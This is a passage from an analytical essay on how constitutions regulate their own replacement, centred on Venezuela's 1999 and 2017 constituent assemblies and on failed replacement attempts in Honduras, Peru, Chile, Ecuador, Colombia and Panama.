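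Comparative research gives another reason for caution. Studies by Donald Lutz (2006) and by Tom Ginsburg and colleagues (2009), both cited by Landau, found that constitutions that are moderately hard to amend last longer than those that are very easy or very hard to amend. Ginsburg's group put the best level of difficulty near India's, where most changes need two-thirds of parliament and some also need the approval of half the states. The usual explanation is that people replace a constitution that is too rigid to adapt. However, these studies measure how long constitutions last, not how democratic they are.

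Landau thinks requiring a referendum for amendments adds little protection, because a leader who can get a change through the legislature can usually win a popular vote as well. He prefers delay. Greece requires two successive parliaments to approve an amendment, one by 50 percent and the other by 60, so an election falls between the votes. An intervening election would stop a party from turning a brief surge of popularity into permanent rules. Colombia also requires two votes, but Congress can hold the first at the end of one session and the second a few weeks later. Nobody has tested across countries whether delay works, partly because existing indexes of amendment difficulty measure it badly.

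The objection is that some surges are not brief. Chávez, Correa and Fidesz all won the next national election after their new constitutions. These results give no reason to assume that they would have failed Landau's test, although they don't prove otherwise, because the winners had written the rules.

Landau and Dixon (2015) warn in *Constraining Constitutional Change* that harder amendment rules can also make replacing the constitution more attractive. A leader who cannot amend it has more reason to call an assembly, particularly if no rules govern how one is called.

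### Rules and courts that limit replacement

Landau therefore argues that constitutions should regulate their own replacement. Few do, and some do so poorly. Germany's Basic Law makes certain principles unamendable, but under its final article the whole document lapses once the German people freely adopt another constitution. The article does not specify how they would do this. Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets the president initiate a constituent assembly and refers to the people's original power. Landau calls this a bad clause because it discourages negotiation.

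His own suggestion is a convening referendum with minimum requirements, for example that at least 10 percent of registered voters take part and perhaps 75 percent of them approve. The convening votes in Colombia in December 1990, Venezuela in 1999 and Ecuador in 2007 all exceeded both figures, so these minimums would have stopped very little. His other, more demanding idea is that voters would have to approve an assembly twice, with an election in between. Venezuela could not have finished in ten months under that rule.

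Defenders of constituent power reply that no clause can bind the people. Landau and Dixon answer that many replacements are not the people's work, so a court that resists one need not be resisting the people. A more practical doubt is why anyone trying to overturn a constitution would obey its rules on replacement. Their answer, which Coenen finds persuasive in his Jotwell review of their article, is that abusive replacements tend to happen in times of turmoil, and a legal obstacle may work as a "speed bump" that gives opponents time to organize. In Bolivia, the dispute over the two-thirds rule used up half of the assembly's year. The argument is modest, and it assumes that opponents are strong enough to use the time.

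Judges could also review a replacement constitution without a specific clause, by holding that any new constitution must respect certain basic principles. Landau and Dixon say that a written clause is clearer and has more popular legitimacy, but that a doctrine made by judges can adapt to tactics nobody foresaw. They suggest tying the doctrine to standards shared across many democracies, which would strengthen the court's position and discourage it from intervening too often.

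Courts risk intervening too often. Landau describes how Colombia's court annulled an amendment on civil service appointments using the same doctrine that stopped Uribe's third term. The court also hinted that a ban on possessing drugs, which would have reversed one of its own rulings, might be a "replacement" of the constitution.

Courts can also be too weak. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, ignored rulings that he had violated the constitution sixteen times in his first two years. A government can also take the slower route of filling a court with supporters, which gives it control of the power to review constitutions. Landau and Dixon give the example of Venezuela, where the opposition won control of the legislature in 2015 and the Supreme Court then nullified the legislature's powers in a series of decisions. They conclude that review works best where courts are already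 strong and independent and where parties or civic groups will insist that the government obey, though countries with those protections need review least.

All these constraints also make it harder to repair a democracy. Dixon and Landau (2022), in *Healing Liberal Democracies*, observe that democracies are repaired through the same mechanisms that erode them, including amendment and replacement. A two-election delay would have slowed Chávez, but it would also slow a government elected to undo his changes.

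### South Africa's two stages

South Africa replaced its old constitution without giving an assembly unlimited power. In 1993 the white minority government, the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties negotiated an interim constitution, which the existing parliament passed into law that December. It contained 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect. In April 1994 all adult South Africans could vote for the first time, and the two houses of the new parliament then sat together as a Constitutional Assembly of 490 members. The assembly had two years to adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The ANC had 312 seats, 15 too few to adopt one alone.

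A new Constitutional Court then had to certify that the text complied with the principles. It refused in September 1996, partly because the draft gave too little protection to the bill of rights and provincial powers. The assembly revised the text, and the court approved it in December.

The process had most of what Landau looks for. The old order authorized the new one, no party could write the constitution alone, and the assembly also served as the parliament under the interim constitution, so it had no rival legislature to close. The court also had an unusually secure basis for its review. Landau stresses that it applied written principles that the parties had agreed on in advance, whereas the Venezuelan judges of 1999 had to derive limits from the "spirit" of a constitution that Chávez was campaigning to abolish.

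A believer in original constituent power would object that party leaders, most of them not yet elected, limited what the first assembly chosen by all South Africans could decide. Colombia's Supreme Court struck out the agreed list of topics for that country's assembly in 1990 for the same reason. South Africans accepted the arrangement because the alternative was probably more violence, and because the principles still left the assembly a great deal to decide.

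It is harder to see how another country could require such a process. Arato built a general theory on cases like this one, in which round-table talks produce an interim constitution and courts supervise the next stage. Landau notes that the cooperation in Arato's theory comes from the political situation, not from any rule in the existing constitution. In 1993 the government could not keep ruling without the ANC, and the ANC could not remove it by force without greater losses than it was willing to accept. Chávez in 1999 and Correa in 2007 had won elections and were confident of winning referendums, and only the opponents they expected to defeat wanted to begin with negotiations.

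## Venezuela 2017–2026: an assembly called under the constitution of 1999

The assembly that wrote Venezuela's 1999 constitution had overridden a sitting congress and supreme court. It included a clause that sets almost no limits on future assemblies, whereas South Africa's negotiators had agreed on limits before the drafters were elected. In 2017 President Nicolás Maduro, who had lost control of the legislature, used the clause to call a new assembly.

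### What Articles 347 to 349 provide

Article 347 of the 1999 constitution, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Venezuela 2009*, places original constituent power in the people. They may exercise it by calling a National Constituent Assembly to transform the state, create a new legal order and write a constitution. This wording closely follows the question Chávez put to voters in April 1999. Under Article 348, the initiative can come from the president with the cabinet, the National Assembly (the single-chamber legislature that replaced Congress) by a two-thirds vote, the municipal councils by a two-thirds vote, or 15 percent of registered voters. Under Article 349, the president cannot object to the new constitution, and the existing authorities cannot obstruct the assembly "in any way".

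The ban on obstruction serves Sieyès's aim of keeping existing institutions from controlling the people who redesign them, but it has no exceptions. A judge who reinstates an official the assembly dismissed is also obstructing it, so the article protects everything the assembly does, not just its drafting of a constitution.

The three articles don't specify how many members an assembly has, how voters elect them, how long they sit, or whether voters must approve the result. The rules for smaller changes are stricter. A partial reform needs a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly and then a referendum, and even an amendment to a single article needs a referendum. A president facing a hostile legislature therefore couldn't pass a partial reform, but could start the process of replacing the whole constitution.

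Chávez had relied on a strained reading of an electoral statute to call his assembly, whereas his successor, Maduro, could cite an article of the constitution. Macía Briedis, in *The Venezuelan Presidential Crisis*, calls this "self-negating constitutionalism", because the constitution recognizes a power above itself and so cannot settle disputes about who holds that power.

### The opposition wins the legislature and loses its powers

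Nicolás Maduro became president after Chávez died in 2013. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, the minimum for the two-thirds majority needed to initiate a constituent assembly. That month the outgoing legislature, which Maduro's party controlled, appointed 13 justices to the Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court.

The tribunal then suspended three opposition deputies from the state of Amazonas over alleged electoral irregularities, which left the opposition short of two-thirds of the full chamber. When the legislature swore them in anyway, the tribunal declared it in contempt in January 2016 and held that the legislature's acts had no legal effect. Periódico Lea recounts that the dispute continued even after the three gave up their seats, and the tribunal annulled many of the legislature's laws. In March 2017 its Constitutional Chamber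 issued rulings 155 and 156, which allowed the tribunal or other bodies to exercise legislative functions. The attorney general, Luisa Ortega Díaz, until then a government ally, called this a break in the constitutional order. The tribunal withdrew parts of the rulings within days, but more than 100 people died in protests over the following four months.

Landau holds that Venezuelan judges were still a check in Chávez's early years. Casal Hernández (2020), in *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela*, finds the same authoritarian tendency in the chamber's rulings from 2000 onwards and describes the chamber as a principal agent in building the government's dominance. On either account, the judges who would rule on Maduro's assembly had already spent more than a year disabling the opposition-controlled legislature.

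### A call without a referendum

Maduro and his cabinet called the assembly by decree on 1 May 2017, without holding a referendum on whether to convene one. A second decree, on 23 May, set the electoral rules, and the next day the electoral council announced that the election would take place on 30 July. Chávez's process had taken nearly twice as long to get from decree to election, because it included such a referendum.

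Critics argued that the constitution required a referendum here too. Article 347 gives the people the power to call an assembly, while Article 348 gives the president only the "initiative". This is clearer in the Spanish text than in the English, because the Spanish makes the people the subject of the verb "convene".

The Constitutional Chamber rejected the argument on 31 May, in ruling 378. It held that no article in the chapter explicitly required a referendum on whether to call an assembly, and that Venezuela had needed a referendum in 1999 only because the old constitution did not provide for an assembly.

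The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Issues Raised by Decree No. 2878* (2017) found several weaknesses in the ruling. The commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, wrote the opinion at the request of the Organization of American States (OAS). It noted that the judges had ignored the difference in wording between the two articles and overlooked their apparent purpose, which was to regulate the procedure followed in 1999, including its referendum. It also argued that if minor amendments must go to the voters, a complete replacement presumably should too.

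Even so, the commission concluded only that the question "may not be considered to have been finally settled", although it wrote elsewhere in the opinion that the president should not be entitled to call an assembly without a referendum. The OAS secretary general, Luis Almagro, publicized the firmer view. According to his summary, published by MercoPress (2017), only the people, not the executive, could convene the election.

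Macía Briedis wanted Maduro gone but disagrees with Maduro's critics about what the constitution requires. He argues that the people's part in convening an assembly could consist of electing its members, since a referendum is also a procedure that somebody has to design. A reader of his article objected that if "initiative" meant the power to convene, 15 percent of voters could impose an assembly on everyone else. Macía Briedis accepted that initiating an assembly must differ from convening it, but still denied that convening it requires a referendum. The weakness of his answer is that voters who opposed the assembly could not reject it in an election and could only stay at home.

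He also argues that if the people's power is truly original, the constitution cannot regulate how they use it. But in that case the constitution also couldn't authorize Maduro to call the assembly, and his authority to do so came from Article 348.

The Venice Commission was more definite about the electoral rules, concluding that only the National Assembly could make them. Voters had at least approved Chávez's rules in the 1999 referendum, whereas Maduro's rested on his decree alone. The commission's conclusion had little practical use because the tribunal had already declared the National Assembly's acts void.

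On 4 June Maduro issued a third decree urging the assembly to put its draft constitution to a referendum, which he could not require it to do.

### Seats by municipality and by occupation

Voters would choose 364 members by territory. Caracas had seven seats, each of the 23 state capitals had two, and each of the remaining 311 municipalities had one. Maroa had one seat for about 2,000 inhabitants, while Caracas had one for roughly every 278,000, so a vote in Maroa carried more than 136 times as much weight as a vote in Caracas.

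The counting method added to the distortion. Small municipalities used winner-take-all voting, but the state capitals used the D'Hondt method, a proportional system. Under D'Hondt, a party with 65 percent of the vote in a two-seat city gets one seat and a rival with 35 percent gets the other, whereas a party that wins 51 percent in each of two small municipalities gets both seats. These rules favored a government whose support was stronger in the countryside than in the cities.

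Another group of members represented seven sectors of society, with one seat for every 83,000 people on a sector's register. The electoral council gave workers 79 seats, pensioners 28, students 24, communes and communal councils 24, peasants and fishers 8, business owners 5 and people with disabilities 5. These add up to 173. With eight members for indigenous peoples, the assembly had 545 seats, the size usually reported. (The Venice Commission gives 181 sectoral seats and a total of 553, apparently because it counted the indigenous members twice.)

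People on a sector's register could vote twice, once by territory and once by sector, while everyone else had one vote. Official bodies, guilds and associations supplied the names for the registers, so workers in the informal economy were likely to be left out. The commission cited a 2012 estimate that these workers made up 47.5 percent of the workforce outside agriculture.

The commission compared the sectoral seats, which Maduro divided by occupation, to the corporate chambers of Franco, Salazar and Mussolini, and quoted Sieyès, who had opposed dividing the nation into orders. Macía Briedis replies that representing sectors or municipalities can be a legitimate democratic choice, and that the United States also overrepresents thinly populated regions. The US Senate does overrepresent them, but Maduro set the assembly's system of representation by decree, ten weeks before an election that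 his own movement had to win.

### The boycott and the disputed turnout

The main opposition parties refused to nominate candidates. On 16 July they held an unofficial vote and said that more than seven million people had rejected the assembly. The organizers burned the voter lists to protect participants from reprisals, so nobody can check the figure.

After the official election on 30 July, the electoral council announced that 8.09 million people had voted, about 41.5 percent of the electorate. Three days later Smartmatic, which had supplied Venezuela's voting machines since 2004, said the announced figure was at least one million too high. The council denied this. If Smartmatic was right, turnout was at most about 36 percent, compared with 46 percent in the July 1999 assembly election.

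No law set a minimum turnout, so the dispute over turnout did not affect the election's legal validity. It mattered because, with no referendum and almost no competition for seats, turnout was the only evidence that the people wanted an assembly. Smartmatic could identify the discrepancy from its own system, but no opposition observers were at the polling stations to help establish the true number.

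Because the opposition boycotted the election, Maduro's allies won every seat, but the assembly lacked the legitimacy that the 1999 assembly had gained from opponents running for seats.

### Three years without a constitution

The assembly opened on 4 August 2017 with Delcy Rodríguez, a former foreign minister, as its president. The next day it dismissed Attorney General Ortega Díaz, who had challenged its creation in court. The constitution gave the National Assembly the power to remove an attorney general after a ruling by the Supreme Tribunal. On 18 August the constituent assembly took over the power to legislate. The National Assembly kept meeting and asserting its authority, but the administration no longer carried out its decisions.

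The constituent assembly called the 2018 presidential election, which Maduro won while his main rivals were barred from running. The International Commission of Jurists' *No Room for Debate* (2019) lists the 2019 budget and a national development plan among the assembly's later acts. The assembly also stripped Juan Guaidó, the head of the legislature, of his immunity. By early 2019 it had not published a draft constitution. Rolando Seijas-Bolinaga, who debated the assembly with Macía Briedis, concluded from the lack of a draft and from the assembly's proceedings that a new constitution was not its main purpose.

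The way the assembly ended supports his view. It extended its original two-year term, then closed in December 2020 without producing a constitution. That same month, Maduro's party won back the National Assembly in an election most of the opposition boycotted, which left him with much less use for a rival body.

### Who recognized it

The 1999 assembly had also removed officials, but its opponents then ran for office under the constitution it wrote, and foreign governments continued to deal with the institutions it created. The 2017 assembly never gained comparable acceptance. That August, twelve governments in the Americas, including those of Brazil, Mexico and Canada, jointly declared in Lima that they would not recognize it. The United States and the European Union also rejected it, while Russia and Cuba supported Maduro.

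At home, the assembly could compel some obedience. In October 2017 it required newly elected state governors to take an oath before it. Four of the five opposition governors did so, and the fifth refused and lost his office. The four governors' choice showed mainly that the assembly controlled access to the posts they had won, although by Schmitt's standard they had consented.

The dispute over recognition grew into a dispute over the presidency. In January 2019 the legislature declared Maduro's new term illegitimate, and Guaidó claimed the acting presidency under the constitution. The United States and dozens of other governments recognized him, but Maduro kept control of the armed forces and the administration. In March, Macía Briedis wrote that the constitution could no longer settle the conflict and that the stronger side would prevail, so both sides were seeking the army's support.

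### After Maduro's capture

US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez, by then his vice-president, became acting president. Two days later a new National Assembly opened under her brother, Jorge Rodríguez. The Plataforma Unitaria, an opposition coalition, called the assembly illegitimate because of the conditions in which it was elected in May 2025. Diario Las Américas (2026) reported that the coalition demanded a transition under constitutional rules and the full restoration of constitutional order.

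The talks that followed have been between Jorge Rodríguez's assembly and former members of the legislature elected in 2015, led by Dinorah Figuera. The authority of both legislatures is contested, and the five-year mandate of the one elected in 2015 ended in 2020, according to América TeVé's *Anuncian inicio de agenda de trabajo*. The United States promoted the talks, which began in August. María Corina Machado, the most popular opposition leader, returned to Venezuela on 25 October, but her movement is not taking part, according to Fakti's *Machado calls for elections in Venezuela in 2027*.

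Both sides invoke the constitution of 1999. Jorge Rodríguez insists that the National Assembly must make any decision the constitution assigns to it, according to Pacheco's state news agency report, *Jorge Rodríguez reitera que diálogo nacional se regirá por la Constitución* (2026). Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that the acting president said in October she would use existing laws and institutions. This position favours the government, which controls those institutions. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) describes a negotiating agenda that covers a new Supreme Tribunal, a new electoral council, and regional elections before a presidential one. Machado rejects that sequence.

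In The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), a US official outlining Washington's timetable says that the tribunal and then the electoral council should be renewed first. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. Mendoza (2026), in *Negociadores obstruyen mandato constitucional sobre convocatoria a elecciones presidenciales*, argues that Maduro's absence is already permanent and that the constitution therefore requires an election. He has a strong case under the constitution's text. Article 233 requires a new election within 30 days if a president leaves permanently in the first four years of a term, and Maduro's current term began in January 2025. Article 234 allows a vice-president to cover a temporary absence for at most six months, and that period had passed by July.

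The plan also depends on the legislature that the opposition calls illegitimate. The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026) reports that this legislature must approve all 32 new justices, and that Washington expected the new tribunal to be in place by mid-December. On 3 December Venezuela still had no election date, and the fifth round of talks was due to begin a week later, according to The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026). If the main parties accept the new judges, that acceptance may make their appointment lawful, as happened with Bolivia's convening clause.

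Articles 347 to 349 remain in force. If Machado or another opponent of the government wins the presidency in 2027, the current legislature could still have more than three years left in its term. The new president would have the same reason to call a constituent assembly that Chávez had in 1999 and Maduro had in 2017. Unless the new tribunal overturns ruling 378, the president would not need to ask the voters first.

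## Proposals that courts, rules or voters stopped, 2009–2026

Chávez, Correa and Morales all got their new constitutions. Between 2009 and 2026, presidents or parties in Honduras, Peru, Chile, Ecuador and Colombia also tried to replace a constitution through a specially elected body, and all failed. A sixth attempt, in Panama, has so far produced only a draft timetable.

### Honduras, 2009: a judge forbids the vote and the army expels the president

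The Honduran constitution of 1982 gave voters no role in amending it and had no procedure for replacing it. Congress could amend it by a vote of two-thirds of all its members, and the next ordinary legislature had to ratify the change by the same majority. Article 374 barred amendments on several subjects, including the length of the presidential term and the ban on re-election. Under Article 239, an official who proposed lifting that ban would lose office immediately and could not hold any other for ten years.

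President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras announced on 24 March 2009 that he would consult the country about a constituent assembly. Hondurans were due to vote that November for a president, a Congress and mayors, using a separate ballot box for each. Zelaya wanted to ask them in June whether to add a fourth box for a vote on convening an assembly.

In *Reforma constitucional, Asamblea Nacional Constituyente y control judicial contencioso administrativo*, Brewer-Carías reconstructs the litigation from the court files. Two public prosecutors challenged the decree on 8 May in an administrative court in Tegucigalpa. Zelaya had given the job of running the vote to the national statistics institute, although only Congress could authorize a referendum, by a two-thirds vote, and only the electoral tribunal could hold one. The state's lawyer, who was formally defending the decree, accepted that the judge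 could suspend it, and the judge did so on 27 May. A day earlier, Zelaya had replaced the decree with another that called the vote a "national opinion survey". On 29 May the judge extended the suspension to any measure with the same aim, whatever its name.

Zelaya's appeal failed because the defendant was the state and he was not its legal representative. He did not answer three notices from the court. On 24 June the armed forces told the judge they were obeying the ruling, and Zelaya dismissed their chief. The Supreme Court suspended the dismissal the next day. Zelaya then led supporters to an air base and took 814 boxes of voting materials. On 26 June the Supreme Court ordered the army to arrest him on four charges, including treason and abuse of authority.

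Soldiers seized Zelaya at his residence before dawn on 28 June, the day of the planned vote. The court had authorized a search only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and had told the army to hand him over to the authorities. The soldiers flew him to Costa Rica instead, although the constitution forbids expelling any Honduran. That afternoon Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya denied writing, and named the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, to replace him.

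Congress had no clear power to replace Zelaya. In *Honduras*, Cassel (2009) reviewed the articles that Congress had cited and found only one that let it replace a president. That article applied when the president was absent, and Zelaya was absent because the army had deported him. Defenders of the removal later relied on Article 239, which Congress had not cited and which doesn't specify who decides that an official has broken it, or on what evidence. The lawful course was a criminal trial before the Supreme Court.

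The Organization of American States suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none. In 2011, a Honduran truth commission concluded that Zelaya's removal was an unconstitutional coup but that he was at fault for ignoring the courts, according to JURIST's *Honduras truth commission says coup against Zelaya was unconstitutional* (2011). Revistazo reported that the commission also found the resignation letter false and attributed about 12 deaths to disproportionate force by police and soldiers. In a legal report for the commission, Noah Feldman, David Landau and Brian Sheppard also found that both sides had probably acted unconstitutionally many times, according to Harvard Law School's *Feldman, Landau and Sheppard recommend constitutional reforms for Honduras*.

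In July 2009, Brewer-Carías praised Honduras's administrative court for defending democracy where Venezuela's judges had not. The court stopped the vote with an order that left no room for Zelaya's interpretation. Brewer-Carías also stressed a change in the question's wording, which he thought turned a consultation into a binding decision. But under either version, a yes in June would only have led to another vote in November, on the same day Hondurans were to elect Zelaya's successor. Zelaya's term ended in January. His opponents feared that an assembly would bring him back or keep him in office. That was possible, given what had happened in Venezuela, but it would still have taken several more steps when the army removed him.

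In 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber declared inapplicable both the ban on re-election and the clause protecting it, which Congress had no power to amend. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, point out that Congress had illegally replaced four of the chamber's five judges in 2012, and that the political forces behind the change were the ones that had ousted Zelaya over the same rule.

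### Peru, 2022: an order that nobody carried out

Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher, won Peru's presidency in 2021 by about 44,000 votes after promising a new constitution. In April 2022 he sent Congress a bill to ask voters whether they wanted a constituent assembly, but a committee shelved it. By December Congress was preparing its third attempt to remove him.

On 7 December, hours before that vote, Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. Peruvians would elect a new Congress "with constituent powers" to write a constitution within nine months. He would rule by decree until the new Congress met, and he would reorganize the courts and the prosecution service. The constitution let him dissolve Congress only if Congress had refused confidence to two cabinets, which it had not done.

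Pedro Castillo's ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police declared that they would not support him. Within about two hours Congress removed him with 101 votes, 14 more than it needed. Critics object that Congress gave him no hearing. His own police escort arrested him on the way to the Mexican embassy, and his vice-president, Dina Boluarte, took office that afternoon. About 50 people died in the protests that followed, in which many demonstrators demanded a constituent assembly. In November 2025 a court sentenced Castillo to more than 11 years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion.

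Chávez had a court ruling and a referendum before his assembly acted against Congress. Castillo had neither, so an officer deciding whether to obey him could cite only his speech as authority.

### Chile, 2019–2023: a convention with no power over anyone else

Chile's constitution was adopted in 1980 under Pinochet's military government. Mass protests broke out in October 2019, and on 15 November most of the parties in Congress agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution. The Communist Party did not join the agreement, partly because it objected to the voting rule. In December Congress amended the existing constitution to include the agreement, so the process began under the old rules.

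Chile's amendment prohibited the claims to original power that Chávez's supporters had made in Venezuela. The old constitution stayed in force while the convention worked, and the convention could not deny its authority. Neither the convention nor any group of its members could claim to exercise sovereignty, take on powers the amendment had not given them, or interfere with other institutions. Venezuela's Supreme Court had only deleted a claim to original power from the assembly's rules.

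The text also had to respect Chile's republican form of government, democratic system, treaties and final court judgments. It could not end an elected official's term early unless it abolished or substantially changed the institution concerned. Five Supreme Court judges, drawn by lot, would hear complaints about procedure. The convention had nine months, which could be extended once by three months, and then had to dissolve. If voters rejected its text, the old constitution would remain in force.

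In October 2020, 78 percent of Chilean voters chose to draft a new constitution, and in May 2021 they elected 155 members to write it, half of them women, with 17 seats reserved for indigenous peoples. Each article needed the support of two-thirds of the members. The parties of the right had insisted on this rule because they expected to win at least a third of the seats, enough to block any article. They needed 52 seats but won 37, while independents did unexpectedly well. The left, the centre-left and the independents had to bargain with one another, but they could reach two-thirds without votes from the right.

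In June 2021, before the opening session, 34 members declared that the convention should not submit to the parties' agreement, but the convention kept the two-thirds rule. It wanted people jailed during the protests to be released, but could only ask other authorities to release them. Its draft would have abolished the Senate, but left it in place until March 2026. Congress kept legislating, and in August 2022 it lowered the majority needed to amend the old constitution to four-sevenths.

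Nearly 62 percent of Chilean voters rejected the draft constitution on 4 September 2022. Voting was compulsory, unlike in the 2020 referendum on whether to write a new constitution, and turnout rose from 7.6 million to about 13 million. The voters who rejected the draft therefore included people who had not voted for a new constitution in 2020.

Congress kept tighter control over the new attempt. It agreed on twelve principles that the text had to respect, appointed 24 experts to write a first draft and named 14 jurists to enforce the principles. A smaller elected council could change the experts' draft by a three-fifths vote. This time the right won 34 of the 51 seats, enough to meet even a two-thirds requirement without help from the left. The Republican Party, which had opposed replacing the constitution at all, took 23 of those seats. The right rewrote much of the draft, which experts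 from across the parties had supported. About 56 percent of voters rejected the result on 17 December 2023.

The voting thresholds did less than their drafters hoped, because in both elections one side of Chilean politics won too few seats to block anything. The ban on interfering with other institutions worked better. After four years and two assemblies, the president, Congress and the courts were still operating under the existing constitution. Supporters of replacement can fairly complain that 78 percent of voters asked for a new constitution and never got one. That happened because voters rejected both drafts, the first written largely by the left and the second largely by the right, and not because of the limits on the convention's powers.

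### Ecuador, 2025: the court insists on its review, and the voters say no

Correa's assembly of 2007 closed Congress on its first day, but the constitution it wrote made it harder to convene another. Under Article 444, only a referendum can call a constituent assembly. The president, two-thirds of the legislature or 12 percent of registered voters can request that referendum, and the question must include the rules for electing the assembly's members. The new text then needs more than half of the valid votes in a second referendum. Under Article 443, the Constitutional Court decides which procedure a proposed change must follow.

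Daniel Noboa, a conservative businessman, won a full term as president in April 2025 with 56 percent of the vote. Unlike Correa in 2007, he had a working majority in the legislature with his allies, but he came into conflict with the Constitutional Court. In August the court suspended parts of the security laws he had sponsored, and he led a march against it in Quito, where billboards displayed the judges' faces. He also sent the court a series of proposed constitutional changes. It rejected a question on reducing the number of legislators because voters would have had too little information to decide, as the Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Dictamen 7-25-RC/25A* (2025) records. A revised version later reached the ballot.

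On 19 September Noboa tried to bypass the judges by signing Decree 148, which called a referendum on a constituent assembly, and sending it straight to the electoral council. A panel of three judges provisionally suspended the decree the same day (Corte Constitucional del Ecuador, 2025). Noboa responded on 20 September with *Decreto Ejecutivo No. 153* (Presidencia de la República del Ecuador, 2025), which attached a statute for the assembly.

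In 2007 Ecuador's electoral authority sided with the president and dismissed 57 members of Congress. In 2025 the electoral council instead forwarded the new decree to the court, which let both sides avoid a confrontation. The Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Dictamen 11-25-RC/25* (2025), issued the next day, held that a decree could not start the process without the court's prior review. The judges then treated the omission as cured because Noboa's legal secretary had written to ask them to hurry.

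The same ruling contains the fullest account of what Article 444 requires. The people must vote three times, to call the assembly, to elect its members and to approve its text. Whoever proposes an assembly must explain why amendment or partial reform would not be enough, though the judges examine the explanation only lightly. The statute must set the number of members, the electoral formula, the districts, the calendar, the length of the session and the majority needed to approve a constitution. The proposal must not seek an assembly with "full powers", the phrase Correa put to voters in 2007. The judges also said that any constituent power must respect human dignity, human rights treaties and the basic norms of international law.

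Two days later, the court's *Dictamen 11-25-RC/25A* (Corte Constitucional del Ecuador, 2025) accepted the question but objected to parts of the preamble and to two articles of the statute. Voters would read the preamble before deciding, so it had to be neutral and could not suggest an answer. *Corte pide a Noboa cambios a su propuesta de referéndum* (Morales, 2025) reports that the articles concerned the election of members and the size of the districts. Noboa's *Decreto Ejecutivo 155* (Presidencia de la República del Ecuador, 2025) replaced both articles and deleted 13 of the preamble's 33 paragraphs, including one that blamed the 2008 constitution for a permissive prison system. On 24 September, the court approved the corrected articles in *Dictamen 11-25-RC/25B* (Corte Constitucional del Ecuador, 2025).

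The confrontation delayed Noboa by five days and left him with a modest assembly. Morales reports that it would have had 80 members and a term of 180 days, which a two-thirds vote of its members could extend once by up to 60 days. It is uncertain whether the assembly would have respected the ban on full powers. Once a new constitution was in force, the court could have reviewed only procedural errors, using the assembly's own rules.

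Published polls had generally favoured yes, but on 16 November 61.58 percent voted against convening an assembly. Voters also rejected the three other questions on the ballot, which would have allowed foreign military bases, ended public funding of parties and reduced the size of the legislature. Noboa accepted the result. The reasons for the defeat are hard to establish. He had not published a draft or said much about what the new constitution would contain, and his decision to end the diesel subsidy had set off a month of protests that autumn. Some voters may have been judging the government more than the assembly, a risk for any president who holds a convening referendum.

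### Colombia, 2024–2026: a proposal that ran out of time

During the 2018 campaign, Gustavo Petro promised on a marble tablet that he would not call a constituent assembly. He won the presidency in 2022, and in March 2024, with his health reform stuck in Congress, he proposed one. His supporters set up a committee to collect signatures.

Citizens can put a bill before Congress with signatures from 5 percent of the electoral roll, a little over two million people, but Congress does not have to pass it. Article 376 leaves the convening law to Congress, so the legislature that had blocked Petro's reforms would have had to approve an assembly meant to get around it. The Constitutional Court then reviews the law for procedural errors before voters decide whether to convene the assembly. A third of the electoral roll must vote in favor, which in 2026 meant nearly 14 million people, compared with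 the 11.3 million who had elected Petro. The members are elected on a separate day, when no other election may be held. While the assembly sits, Congress can still legislate but cannot amend the constitution.

Petro could not run again and his term was due to end on 7 August 2026, so he needed a successor who would continue the plan. In the first round of the presidential election, Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing lawyer, won more than 10.5 million votes and finished ahead of Petro's ally Iván Cepeda. Semana's *Tras la derrota en primera vuelta, la izquierda cambia de libreto* (2026) reports that, with two weeks left before the runoff, Cepeda's side dropped the assembly from its campaign as it courted the centre. The committee suspended its work but said it was still convinced that Colombia needed an assembly. Analysts told the magazine that the retreat was only an electoral promise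 until the committee formally dissolved and its initiative was withdrawn from Congress.

The proposal's supporters dropped it because they thought it was losing them votes; no court or legislature had voted it down. They had to weigh this because the rules required so many steps that the process could not finish before Petro left office. Chávez, by contrast, had started his own process on the first day of a five-year term.

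### Panama: a draft timetable to 2029

Panama's government has chosen a slow schedule for adopting a new constitution. Miguel Antonio Bernal, the official in charge of constitutional affairs, presented the dates, which he calls preliminary, to the cabinet, according to TVN's *Proceso constituyente avanza*. Voters would elect the assembly in March or April 2027. It would meet in May and June, while the legislature is in recess, and a public information campaign would follow. The referendum would take place in July 2028, and the new constitution would take effect on 1 January 2029.

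The dates in Bernal's plan do not fit the existing constitution well. Article 314 provides for what it calls a parallel constituent assembly, which works alongside the legislature and cannot shorten the terms of officials already in office. It gives the assembly six to nine months, but Bernal's plan allows two. It also requires a referendum three to six months after the text is published, but Bernal's plan leaves about a year. The government will have to change the dates, amend the article, or claim that an assembly can meet on some other authority. Venezuelans argued in 1999 about whether such a claim was valid.

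### Which of these barriers Venezuela had in 1999

| | What stopped or slowed the process | Did Venezuela have it in 1999? |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | A court order against the vote, then the president's unlawful expulsion | Courts could review the decree, but they allowed the consultation |
| Peru | Refusal by the army, police and ministers, and removal by Congress | Yes, though Chávez gave them no comparable order to refuse |
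| Chile | Written limits on the convention, then two ratifying referendums | A ratifying referendum, but no comparable limits |
| Ecuador | Compulsory prior review, then a convening referendum | A convening referendum, but no compulsory prior review |
| Colombia | A law from Congress, a one-third approval threshold and a presidential election | No |
| Panama | The government's own timetable, and protected terms of office | No |

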